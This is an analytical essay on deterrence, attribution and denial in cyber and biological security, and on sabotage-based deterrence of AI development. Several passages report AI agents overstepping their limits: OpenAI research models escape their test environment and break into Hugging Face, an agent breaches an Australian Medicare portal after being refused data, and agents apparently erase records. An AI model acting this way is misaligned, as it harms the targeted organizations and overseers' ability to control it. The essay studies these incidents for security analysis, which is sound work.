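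The firms can wait until the second month because a firm gains only 4 from one month of cheating and still has years of profits to lose. But if a violation wins a decisive advantage, the others can no longer punish the violator afterwards.

If the monitors in Gan's example reported their findings only every six months, the follower could begin a secret advance just after a report. The next report would come at month six, and the one at month 12 would be too late, so only findings from the first six months could help. The chance of catching the follower in time would fall from 32% to 17%. Restoring the deterrent would take twice as many findings, again more than either country would pay for. With annual reports, even perfect monitoring would catch nobody in time.

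Batching still makes sense for minor breaches, such as an incomplete declaration that could be an honest mistake. Inspectors could review a year's worth of these breaches together but report signs of a large secret program immediately.

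## Reducing the gains from attack instead of threatening punishment

Denial doesn't require the defender to identify the attacker, because it reduces what every potential attacker could gain, including those the defender doesn't know about.

Hardening a target, for example by repairing a software flaw, makes an attack less likely to succeed. Redundancy means keeping spares so that losing one part doesn't stop the whole system, and fast recovery limits how long the damage lasts. Nye's examples range from expensive measures, such as stockpiling spare power transformers, to cheap ones, such as training navigators to steer by the stars in case satellite positioning fails.

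Suppose an attack costs *k* to prepare, succeeds with probability *s*, and is worth *g* if it succeeds. The suspect refrains when

*s* × *g* − *k* < *F* × [*p*(guilty) − *p*(innocent)].

Better attribution or a harsher penalty raises the right-hand side, and denial lowers the left. If *g* is 100, *k* is 10 and *s* is 60%, the attack is worth 50, so an effective threat of 30 doesn't prevent it. If hardening cuts the chance of success to 35%, the attack is worth only 25, and the same threat is enough to deter it. Without a threat of punishment, the defender would have to cut the chance of success below 10%.

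### Blame dilution in reverse

Baliga and colleagues prove that when one suspect's gains from attacking rise, no suspect attacks less. They note that better defences may reduce attackers' gains but don't work out the consequences, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from their model. Because the model has exactly one equilibrium for any set of gains, the result also implies that if defences lower one suspect's gains, no suspect attacks more. The others may attack less, because that suspect is now less likely to be blamed for their attacks.

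In the earlier example, there were two suspects whose gains could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the defender repairs a flaw that only A knows how to exploit, which lowers all of A's possible gains by 0.2.

| | A's attack rate | B's attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 42% | 42% |
| A's gains fall, B does not react | 30% | 42% |
| A's gains fall, B reacts (equilibrium) | 28% | 36% |
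| Both suspects' gains fall by 0.2 | 22% | 22% |

The repair doesn't directly affect B's attacks, but evidence against B now produces a suspicion of 75% instead of 70%, so B gives up some attacks. A's attack rate drops by 14 points. It would have dropped by 20 if A's risk of retaliation had stayed the same, but A now looks less suspicious, so that risk is lower. The drop in B's rate roughly makes up the difference.

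Good defences can also make a defender more hesitant to retaliate, because a larger share of its alarms will be false. The reversed result implies that this hesitation can partly offset the benefit of better defences but can't leave the defender facing more attacks than before.

### Can a defender rely on defence alone?

Nye doesn't think denial is enough on its own. Good defences stop most unsophisticated attackers, but the military or intelligence agency of a major power will probably get through. He therefore wants to combine denial with punishment, norms and entanglement. Entanglement needs no attribution, because an attack automatically harms the attacker too. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan by selling some of China's huge dollar holdings. China's central bank pointed out how much this would hurt China, and the government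 agreed with the bank. North Korea, which trades little with the rest of the world, has much less to lose. Norms depend partly on attribution, since a government can't shame a state for breaking one without naming it.

Critics of pure defence object that it lets attackers keep trying. In a 2015 Senate hearing that Nye quotes, Senator Angus King complained that "you cannot defend, defend, defend, defend and never punch back". If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

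Whether the attacker will make 50 attempts depends on what each one costs. Suppose success is worth 100 and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. If an attempt costs 10, the attacker loses 5 on average and should give up. If it costs 1, the attacker gains 4 on average and should continue. Defenders can therefore discourage attackers by wasting their time and tools as well as by blocking them. Nye mentions that a victim can do this without knowing who the attacker is, by publishing the attacker's code so that others can repair the flaw it exploits. If the attacker spent a lot to find that flaw, losing the use of it is a real punishment.

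The researchers Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in 2017 that deterrence is the wrong strategy for cyberspace, where rivals are in constant contact and most hostile operations are too minor to justify armed retaliation. They proposed that a state continuously disrupt its adversaries by finding and interfering with their tools and servers, and by closing flaws before anyone can exploit them. US Cyber Command adopted this approach, called persistent engagement, in 2018. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* treats it as partly a form of deterrence, because it also raises adversaries' costs.

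Disruption requires less attribution than punishment does. Shutting down the Pakistani spy group's servers, for example, would also have cut off Turla, the Russian group that was secretly using them. But a server that hackers use may belong to an innocent company in a neutral country, and that country's government could see the disruption as an attack.

The effects may also be brief. In October 2020 Cyber Command reportedly disrupted Trickbot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, and Microsoft took legal action against its servers. Trickbot was active again by early 2021. Delaying criminals for a few months can still be worthwhile, particularly just before an election, but the defender has to keep repeating the disruption.

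### AI-assisted break-ins in autumn 2026

AI lets attackers make repeated attempts with much less effort. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, describes a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the hacker simply asked a model to find a way in. The AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

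The officials found that none of the weaknesses were new and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly every attack they had seen. This is good evidence for denial, but many organizations had not taken the standard precautions, so the attacks happened anyway. The finding also covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the current frameworks are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier.

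Attribution is also getting harder. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, so investigators can't recognize them by their usual tools. A defender in this position has more reason to spend extra money on security than on identifying its attacker.

A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gave a more worrying assessment. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. The reassuring November finding may not last, because it concerned attackers exploiting known weaknesses.

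Defenders have the same technology. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But fixes can also cause problems, and Johnson mentions American outages that seem to have resulted partly from widespread patching. David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. The main concern in Sulmeyer (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, is scale, because a shortage of experts has so far limited large attacks and AI removes much of that limit.

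### Stopping an outbreak whoever started it

Biological attacks are even harder to deter by threatening punishment. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that within a decade tens of thousands of people might each be able to start a pandemic alone. No government could watch them all, and some might not care what happened to them afterwards. Esvelt proposed delaying access to dangerous knowledge and materials, detecting any outbreak early, and preventing nearly all infections.

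Early detection would involve sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater and looking for anything that is spreading exponentially. This could reveal a virus nobody has seen before, even one that infects people long before they feel ill. If infections double every three days, an outbreak noticed 12 days sooner is one-sixteenth the size.

Reliable protective equipment would let essential workers keep supplying food, water and power. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could clean indoor air. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and these measures prevent 70% of infections, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. The measures work equally well against an attack, a laboratory accident and a natural outbreak, which helps explain why RAND's players gave disease surveillance top priority. But nobody has tried all these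 measures together in a pandemic, and stockpiled equipment helps only if people receive it and wear it.

Tracing an engineered organism to its maker would add a threat of punishment. In a public competition in 2020, the best computer models matched about four in five engineered DNA sequences to the laboratory that designed them. But all the laboratories had contributed designs to the same public collection, so the list of suspects was complete. A secret weapons program wouldn't be on such a list, and a careful attacker could imitate another laboratory's designs. If tracing became reliable despite these problems, it could deter governments and scientists with something to lose, but not someone who expected to die in the pandemic.

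### Moving to a softer target

The 2020 model has only one defender, so it can't show whether attackers who give up on one target move to another. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that airport metal detectors had sharply reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased. The NCSC warned in 2025 of a growing divide between organizations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind, which would give attackers easier targets to move to.

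CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026 showed how quickly an attacker might adapt. Members of Congress defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. As the defenders protected the main transport hubs, it moved on to logistics software and IT services, then to undefended AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo.

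The exercise is useful for finding gaps in a defence, but it provides little evidence about how much denial deters. The agent had tokens to use and no option to refrain from attacking, so it could only respond to a stronger defence by attacking somewhere else.

Real attackers sometimes give up instead of moving to another target. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of local crime prevention and found signs of displacement in 26% of the comparisons and signs that crime had also fallen nearby in 27%. Hidden protection is especially unlikely to push crime next door. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in 1998 that when some car owners installed concealed tracking devices, car theft fell across whole cities because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. A visible steering-wheel lock, by contrast, mainly diverts thieves to other cars.

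### Why organizations spend too little

An organization's safety often depends on other people's precautions. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this problem in 2003 with the example of airlines that transfer bags to one another without checking them again. Prosecutors said the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 first traveled on another airline's flight from Malta.

Suppose a break-in costs a company $1 million, and $80,000 of security would eliminate a 10% risk of a direct break-in. If all the company's partners are secure, the protection is worth $100,000, so the company buys it. Now suppose it has ten insecure partners, each with an independent 3% chance of passing on a break-in that the company's own security can't stop. The chance that no partner passes one on is about 74%, so the protection is worth only about $74,000, assuming a second break-in does no further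 harm. The company doesn't buy it, and its partners may reason the same way.

Universal security and universal neglect can therefore both be stable, as with collective punishment of many suspects. Persuading a few well-connected companies to invest may be enough to persuade the others. Governments can also set minimum standards, make companies liable for harm they pass on, or provide protection themselves. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. Futurescot reports that Britain is planning a national "Cyber Shield" that uses AI to identify and respond to attacks across the country.

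Some harms can't be undone, however much the defender spends. Backups can restore deleted files, but they can't make stolen files secret again, and no recovery plan can bring back people killed in an attack. The defender has to rely on preventing such harms, and if a single successful attack would be catastrophic, even a 1% chance of success per attempt may be far too high.

### When denial and punishment help each other

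Basic defences can make punishment more accurate by removing minor suspects. In the earlier example, an unlisted actor C reduced the probability that B was guilty from 70% to 47%. Defences that stop C but not B return that probability to 70%. Resilience also gives the defender time to investigate, because a government that can restore power in a day is under less pressure to retaliate quickly. Nye points out that a defender who wants to threaten retaliation also needs weapons that will still work after an attack.

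Punishment helps denial by making repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. If cheap AI tools make each attempt worth 4 to the attacker, a 5% chance per attempt of a penalty of 100 is enough to deter them. Investigators could therefore miss 19 attempts out of 20 and still deter the attacker.

Whether a limited budget is better spent on security or on identifying attackers depends partly on the number of suspects. Suppose A and B would each gain 40 from an attack and each face an effective threat of 30. Security that lowers the gain to 25 would deter both. For the same money, the defender could learn to recognize A's methods, which would raise the threat to A to 50 but do little directly to deter B. Security is the better choice here. If it lowered the gain only to 35, however, it would deter neither, and the money would be better spent on investigating A.

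Reducing the gains from attack can conflict with preparing to punish attackers, even when there is enough money for both. Watching an intruder for a few weeks may reveal who it is, but also gives it more time to steal files. A government that discovers a software flaw can either report it so that everyone can repair it, or keep it secret for use in retaliation. It can't do both, because the repair would also protect its enemies' computers.

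## AI agents and open-weight models as new suspects

Most of the attackers described so far were people working for a state, a gang or an armed group, and investigators often recognized them by their tools, skill and habits. An AI agent, a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a task over many steps, can now do much of the attackers' work. This changes the evidence an attack leaves and who might be responsible for it.

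Investigators have long identified groups by code that nobody else used, like the snippet in the North Korean example. This method stops working if many attackers download the same agent software and use similar models for the rest of the work. Attackers can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run them privately and remove their safeguards.

AI also makes an attacker's skill a weaker clue to their identity. Suppose states carry out 90 difficult intrusions a year and everyone else carries out 10. A difficult intrusion is then 90% likely to be the work of a state. If cheap AI lets everyone else carry out 90 as well, that probability drops to 50%.

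Finally, an agent may break into a system without anyone ordering it to, and its owner may not be watching. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Some 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly 90 each.

### How far suspicion falls

In the first example of Bayes' rule, evidence that favored A over B by three to one raised the suspicion of A from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that A and B are states that each cause a quarter of all incidents, that unaffiliated users and unsupervised agents cause the other half, and that the newcomers' traces fit either state equally well. Evidence against A then appears after 75% of A's attacks, 25% of B's and 50% of the newcomers', so the suspicion of A is

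(0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1875 / 0.5 = 37.5%.

Even if the defender could always tell A's attacks from B's, its suspicion of A would rise only to 50%. It also needs evidence that distinguishes states from other suspects. If it intercepted a message that was nine times as likely to exist if a state was responsible as if one wasn't, its suspicion of A would rise from 37.5% to 67.5%.

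Both states attack more when they are suspected less, though the extra attacks bring back some of the suspicion. If A and B each attacked twice as often, the original evidence would put the suspicion of A at 50%. But threats of retaliation don't deter unsupervised agents, so a tougher defender can't remove the cover that these agents give the states.

### The July 2026 intrusion in Taiwan

Over four days in July 2026, a team of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attackers built the system from two open-source agent frameworks. Dream, the Israeli security company that uncovered the campaign, recovered what it called the agents' "complete operational workspace", according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*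 (AsiaOne, 2026). Even so, Dream couldn't determine which model the agents had used.

Knowing which AI model was used helps most in finding the culprit when a company hosts the model, because the company may have records of the user. If anyone can download the model, knowing which one was used reveals little about who was running it.

*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that experts suspect Chinese hackers, but neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm where the attack came from. Taiwan's digital ministry said only that the source was overseas and that the ministry had fully investigated it, so officials may know more than they have made public.

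Taiwan has strong grounds for suspecting China, whatever traces the agents left. Its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025. Suppose this record makes Taiwan 90% sure that China is behind an intrusion of this kind before it examines any evidence. If the agents' traces fit every suspect equally well, then by Bayes' rule Taiwan should still be 90% sure after examining them. Another state could exploit this by attacking Taiwan with the same public tools.

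Reports also differ on how independent the agents were. Dream called it the first nearly autonomous attack on a government, while the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI assistance. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by AsiaOne, pointed out that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. A threat of punishment might therefore have deterred that person or organization.

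### A culprit nobody had listed

The same month, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company didn't know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or bypassed the safeguards of a hosted one.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the culprits were OpenAI's own models, mainly an unreleased research model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities, and they got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. OpenAI says it did not intend any of this. Anyone who had retaliated against the hacking group that seemed most likely to be responsible would have hit an innocent party, however carefully they had compared the groups.

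Nobody at OpenAI had weighed the gains from attacking Hugging Face against the risk of being punished, so the threat of punishment could have helped only by making the company more careful beforehand. That effect still depends on how often investigators can trace incidents to the developer responsible. Suppose precautions cost a developer 5 and cut the chance of an incident from 10% to 2%, and the penalty for an incident is 100. If investigators trace every incident, the precautions save 8 in expected penalties and are worth taking. If they trace only half, the precautions save 4, which is less than they cost, so the developer does better without them.

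### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and the victim didn't notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

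The table combines this account with Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting on the September 15 and 22 contacts.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
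| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

There is no sign that Australian officials knew of the breach before they read the email, let alone that they suspected anyone else. The detection failure lasted 12 weeks and ended only because the company responsible came forward.

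OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old test and training records after the Hugging Face intrusion, and reported it about a month later. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation first but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also thought OpenAI had taken too long. The government had a shorter delay of its own, as the news took nine days to get from a public inbox to Albanese's office.

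Governments that want companies to admit such breaches should punish hidden ones much more severely than reported ones. If outsiders would discover a quarter of hidden breaches, a company does better by reporting only when the penalty for a hidden breach is more than four times the penalty for a reported one.

### Can outsiders recognize a runaway agent?

Outsiders had independently found part of the story. On September 23, the day Albanese announced the breach, the research lab Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers had used public records from a web security service to find hacking attempts against the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American data providers. They linked the attempts on the institute and one of the American providers to OpenAI's agents based on the attempts'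 targets, tactics and timing.

They could make this comparison because OpenAI had already confirmed that an earlier swarm of agents was its own. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable et al., 2026) described failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that the tactics were consistent with OpenAI's agents, but that this time the researchers did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to the company. The data the agents were looking for at the Department of Education seemed to match a question in a Google benchmark, which any developer could be using to test its agents.

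The researchers were therefore unsure which company was responsible, but they had good reason to think the culprits were agents doing ordinary research. The agents made more than 200,000 requests to the Department of Education's site while looking for school statistics, which a spy would be unlikely to do. The earlier example assumed that the newcomers' traces fit either state equally well, which now seems too pessimistic for today's unsupervised agents. If investigators could recognize and set aside four-fifths of the newcomers' incidents, the suspicion of A would recover from 37.5% to 62.5%.

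That recovery might not last. Once governments accept that agents sometimes break into systems by accident, a state can disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. A state caught using its own agents can also say that nobody ordered them to attack. Records of the agents' instructions could settle the question, but probably only the state would have them.

### What the company hosting a model can see

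An attacker that uses a hosted model sends its requests through the hosting company's computers, where the company can look for misuse and report it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models for espionage. Csernatoni and Pawlak call this the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. Victims who had seen only their own networks would have had much less evidence.

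This source of evidence has large gaps. Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see how they use it and may have nothing to report.

Provider reporting can help even if attackers respond by switching to open-weight models. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker, punishment means a loss of 100, and the risk of punishment is 10% with either kind of model. A hosted model gives the attack a 60% chance of success, so the attacker's expected gain is 60 − 10 = 50. An open-weight model gives it a 40% chance, so the expected gain is 40 − 10 = 30. If reporting raises the risk of punishment with the hosted model to 40%, the expected gain from using that model falls to 20, and the attacker switches. The attacker now expects to gain 30 instead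 of 50, even though no provider will catch it. But once open-weight models are equally good at hacking, the attacker can switch without losing anything.

### AI as an investigator

AI can also speed up the investigation. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Restricting open-weight models would take a useful tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

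The analysis showed what the intruders had done and which credentials they had touched, but Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion. In Rid and Buchanan's terms, AI sped up the technical layer of attribution. That may give officials more time for the harder question of who was responsible. The extra time helps most when they have to respond quickly.

Investigators can also work quickly once they know whom to look for. After the reports about Australia and the Department of Education, the forensics company Asymmetric Security took only days to trace about six months of activity by OpenAI's agents across 55 websites. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) adds that Asymmetric Security found evidence of unusual tactics for erasing records. Other traces may therefore be missing.

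### Will confident attribution become impossible?

Recent successes suggest that it won't, at least against large organizations. On August 26, 2026, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter, which Chinese contractors had used to scan networks for weaknesses and to relay their traffic. According to Lee, the contractors worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. NASA and the US Senate were among their targets.

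This case is only partial evidence about AI-run attacks. People had built the system years before agents could do such work, and it had been operating since 2018. Investigators therefore had eight years to find a mistake. In an AI-run attack, shared AI software could also replace the kind of distinctive tools these contractors used.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, provides a better test. In August it reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. TeamT5 could still tell which groups were attacking, although the models were available to everyone. But it may have recognized them only because it had been watching them for years, and it couldn't count attacks by groups it failed to recognize.

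An organization that uses AI in its attacks still leaves other evidence. Spies have to pay for servers, hire people and use the files they steal, and informants or intercepted messages can reveal who gave the orders. Someone who downloads a model, attacks once and never uses the results leaves much less evidence. A state could try to do the same by using new people, servers and software for a single major attack. Such an attack would provoke a much larger investigation, but investigators would have fewer of the state's old habits to recognize.

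## Restraint in AI development when violators and saboteurs are hard to identify

Limits on AI development create two separate problems of blame. If a state or company breaks a limit, the defenders are the states and companies that kept to it. They may not know who broke it, and the suspects are other developers. If someone then sabotages a project that seems to have broken the limit, the defender is the project's developer or its government, which may not know who the saboteur was and has all the developer's rivals as suspects.

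### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that involves both problems. It concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had such AI might dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to sabotage any project to build it before it is finished, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

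In the escalation that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, rivals would begin by spying on a state's AI project, then secretly tamper with training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling, fire missiles at it, or finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another about these steps in advance. They also recommend building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

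In Snyder's terms, threatening sabotage is mostly deterrence by denial, because sabotage makes the project fail. Critics at RAND objected that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well continue. Iklé made a similar point about treaties, that threatening only to cancel a violator's gain is a weak deterrent. But a state whose project is sabotaged also loses what it spent. If a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, the threat deters it once the chance of sabotage is above 80%.

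### A punishment that looks like an accident

Large training runs are unpredictable, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this helps disguise many cyberattacks. They count this as an advantage, since such attacks cause little diplomatic trouble. But disguising attacks conflicts with their aim of making each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack.

Suppose rivals sabotage 10% of large training runs, always successfully, and a fifth of the rest fail by accident. When a run fails, the chance that sabotage was the cause is

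0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36%.

A developer that doesn't realize its project was sabotaged will probably look for a bug and try again. The attack delays the project but hardly changes what the developer expects to happen next time. Likewise, while Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, Stuxnet could slow Iran's nuclear program but not deter Iran from continuing it.

If the developer does trace the attack, it may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China might risk American dominance rather than sabotage an American project, because nuclear retaliation is possible under the 2018 American policy.

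A state could partly escape this dilemma by publicizing its general willingness to sabotage without admitting to any particular attack. If the developer believed that rivals sabotage half of all such runs, it would be 83% sure that sabotage had caused a given failure. Even a false claim might be enough. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that China could say it had hidden malicious code in an American model, which might stop the United States from trusting that model with military work.

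### Can rivals tell when to act?

To sabotage a project in time, rivals have to know how close it is to success. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers, which are relatively easy to count, can be a poor guide because better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than leading American ones.

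According to the essay, progress may also be too fast, and spread over too many laboratories, for spies to follow. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because the same operation that monitors a rival can steal its technology. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss an important advance. For example, the United States might attack after seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, or it might overlook a breakthrough in how Chinese models work.

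It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to these critics that in most projections recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that a line needn't be exact to deter. No country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although the United States has never specified how much damage would bring a nuclear response. If all other communication fails, they say, early sabotage can show a developer that it has crossed a line.

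But sabotage can send that message only if the developer recognizes it as deliberate, so this argument doesn't work for attacks that pass for accidents. It may also be hard to detect when a developer crosses the proposed line. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If these companies hand the work to AI one task at a time, outsiders will struggle to tell when people have stopped playing a meaningful part.

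Delaney allows for many of these doubts and estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three personal judgments: an about 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that China would then seriously disrupt American development, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down.

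### Does it matter who the saboteur is?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer regardless of who the saboteur is. They are right about the developer's decision, but attribution still matters for how the victim responds. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's code and methods. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. If Russia did so and the United States retaliated against China, Russia would have harmed both of its competitors.

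Poor attribution also makes it safer to sabotage projects that haven't exceeded any limit. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect to lose its project if "any" rival finds the risk unacceptable. This resembles an alliance in which one member's vote is enough to trigger retaliation. Suppose each rival independently has a 30% chance of sabotaging a dangerous project and a 10% chance of sabotaging an acceptable one.

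| Number of rivals | Chance that someone sabotages a dangerous project | Chance that someone sabotages an acceptable project | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 2 | 51% | 19% | 32 points |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 42 points |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 32 points |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 12 points |

The threat of sabotage deters a developer only to the extent that breaking the limit makes sabotage more likely. The first few rivals strengthen the threat, but after about five, each additional rival weakens it, because a developer that keeps to the limit will probably suffer sabotage anyway.

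Real rivals wouldn't act independently, because each might wait for another to take the risk. If a rival would lose a fifth as much by carrying out sabotage as it would gain from stopping the project, a lone rival would always act. With five rivals who can't coordinate, the chance that nobody acts is 13% in the symmetric equilibrium. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch. It could reduce both problems if using it required the consent of several states, but a state would have to let its rivals install it.

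### How far the theory of imperfect attribution applies

The judgments in this table are inferences from Baliga and colleagues' model and from the work on collective punishment. Baliga and colleagues did not write about limits on AI development.

| Result | What it requires | Finding who broke a limit | Finding the saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame dilution | Several suspects fit the same evidence | Partly holds: large data centers have known owners, but secret sites may not | Holds: several states have the motive and the ability |
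| Better evidence can backfire | The defender decides case by case, and suspects know what it can detect | Likely if inspection methods are public and penalties are not fixed | Less likely, since developers can keep their forensic methods secret |
| Commitment helps | The defender knows its error rates and can bind itself | Possible with tested inspections and automatic penalties | Doubtful between nuclear powers |
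| Mimicry | The guilty can produce evidence against others | Limited: nobody can easily fake a rival's data center | Holds: saboteurs can borrow tools and servers |
| Collective punishment | Suspects believe the threat | Holds: everyone else can resume development | Fails: no state would attack every nuclear-armed suspect |

Saboteurs may do little to dilute each other's blame if accidents are common. In the earlier example, suppose China and Russia each sabotage 5% of training runs. When a run fails, suspicion of each is 18%. If China doubles its rate, suspicion of China rises to 31% but suspicion of Russia falls only to 16%, because Russia's main cover is the chance that nobody sabotaged the run.

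Stolen models could help violators of a limit mimic other developers. If a state stole a company's model and secretly trained it further, the result might behave like the original. Investigators who found the system could then blame the company, even though it had broken no rule.

### When one developer's racing makes others race

In the 2020 model, one suspect's attacks affect the other suspects only by changing whom the defender blames. AI developers also compete directly, so one developer's violation gives the others a reason to violate even when everyone knows who violated first.

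*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a slower pace. When it is high, they can, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium of the basic model. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, so a firm may race only because it expects its rival to. The 2020 model, by contrast, always has exactly one equilibrium.

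Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if firms can hide new models before releasing them. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose that safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and that a year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 39%. Suppose also that the firms value profits a year away at 55% of profits today. By the paper's formulas, if the risk of disaster is 26% for each year that development is ahead of safety, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if new models stay hidden for no more than seven months. If the risk is 33%, the limit rises to 27 months, because the higher risk makes winning a race worth less.

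With two firms, each knows who cheated. Among many firms, the threat to race would punish all of them for one firm's cheating, like the threat to end the pause in Gan's model. A false alarm about one firm could therefore end restraint by all of them.

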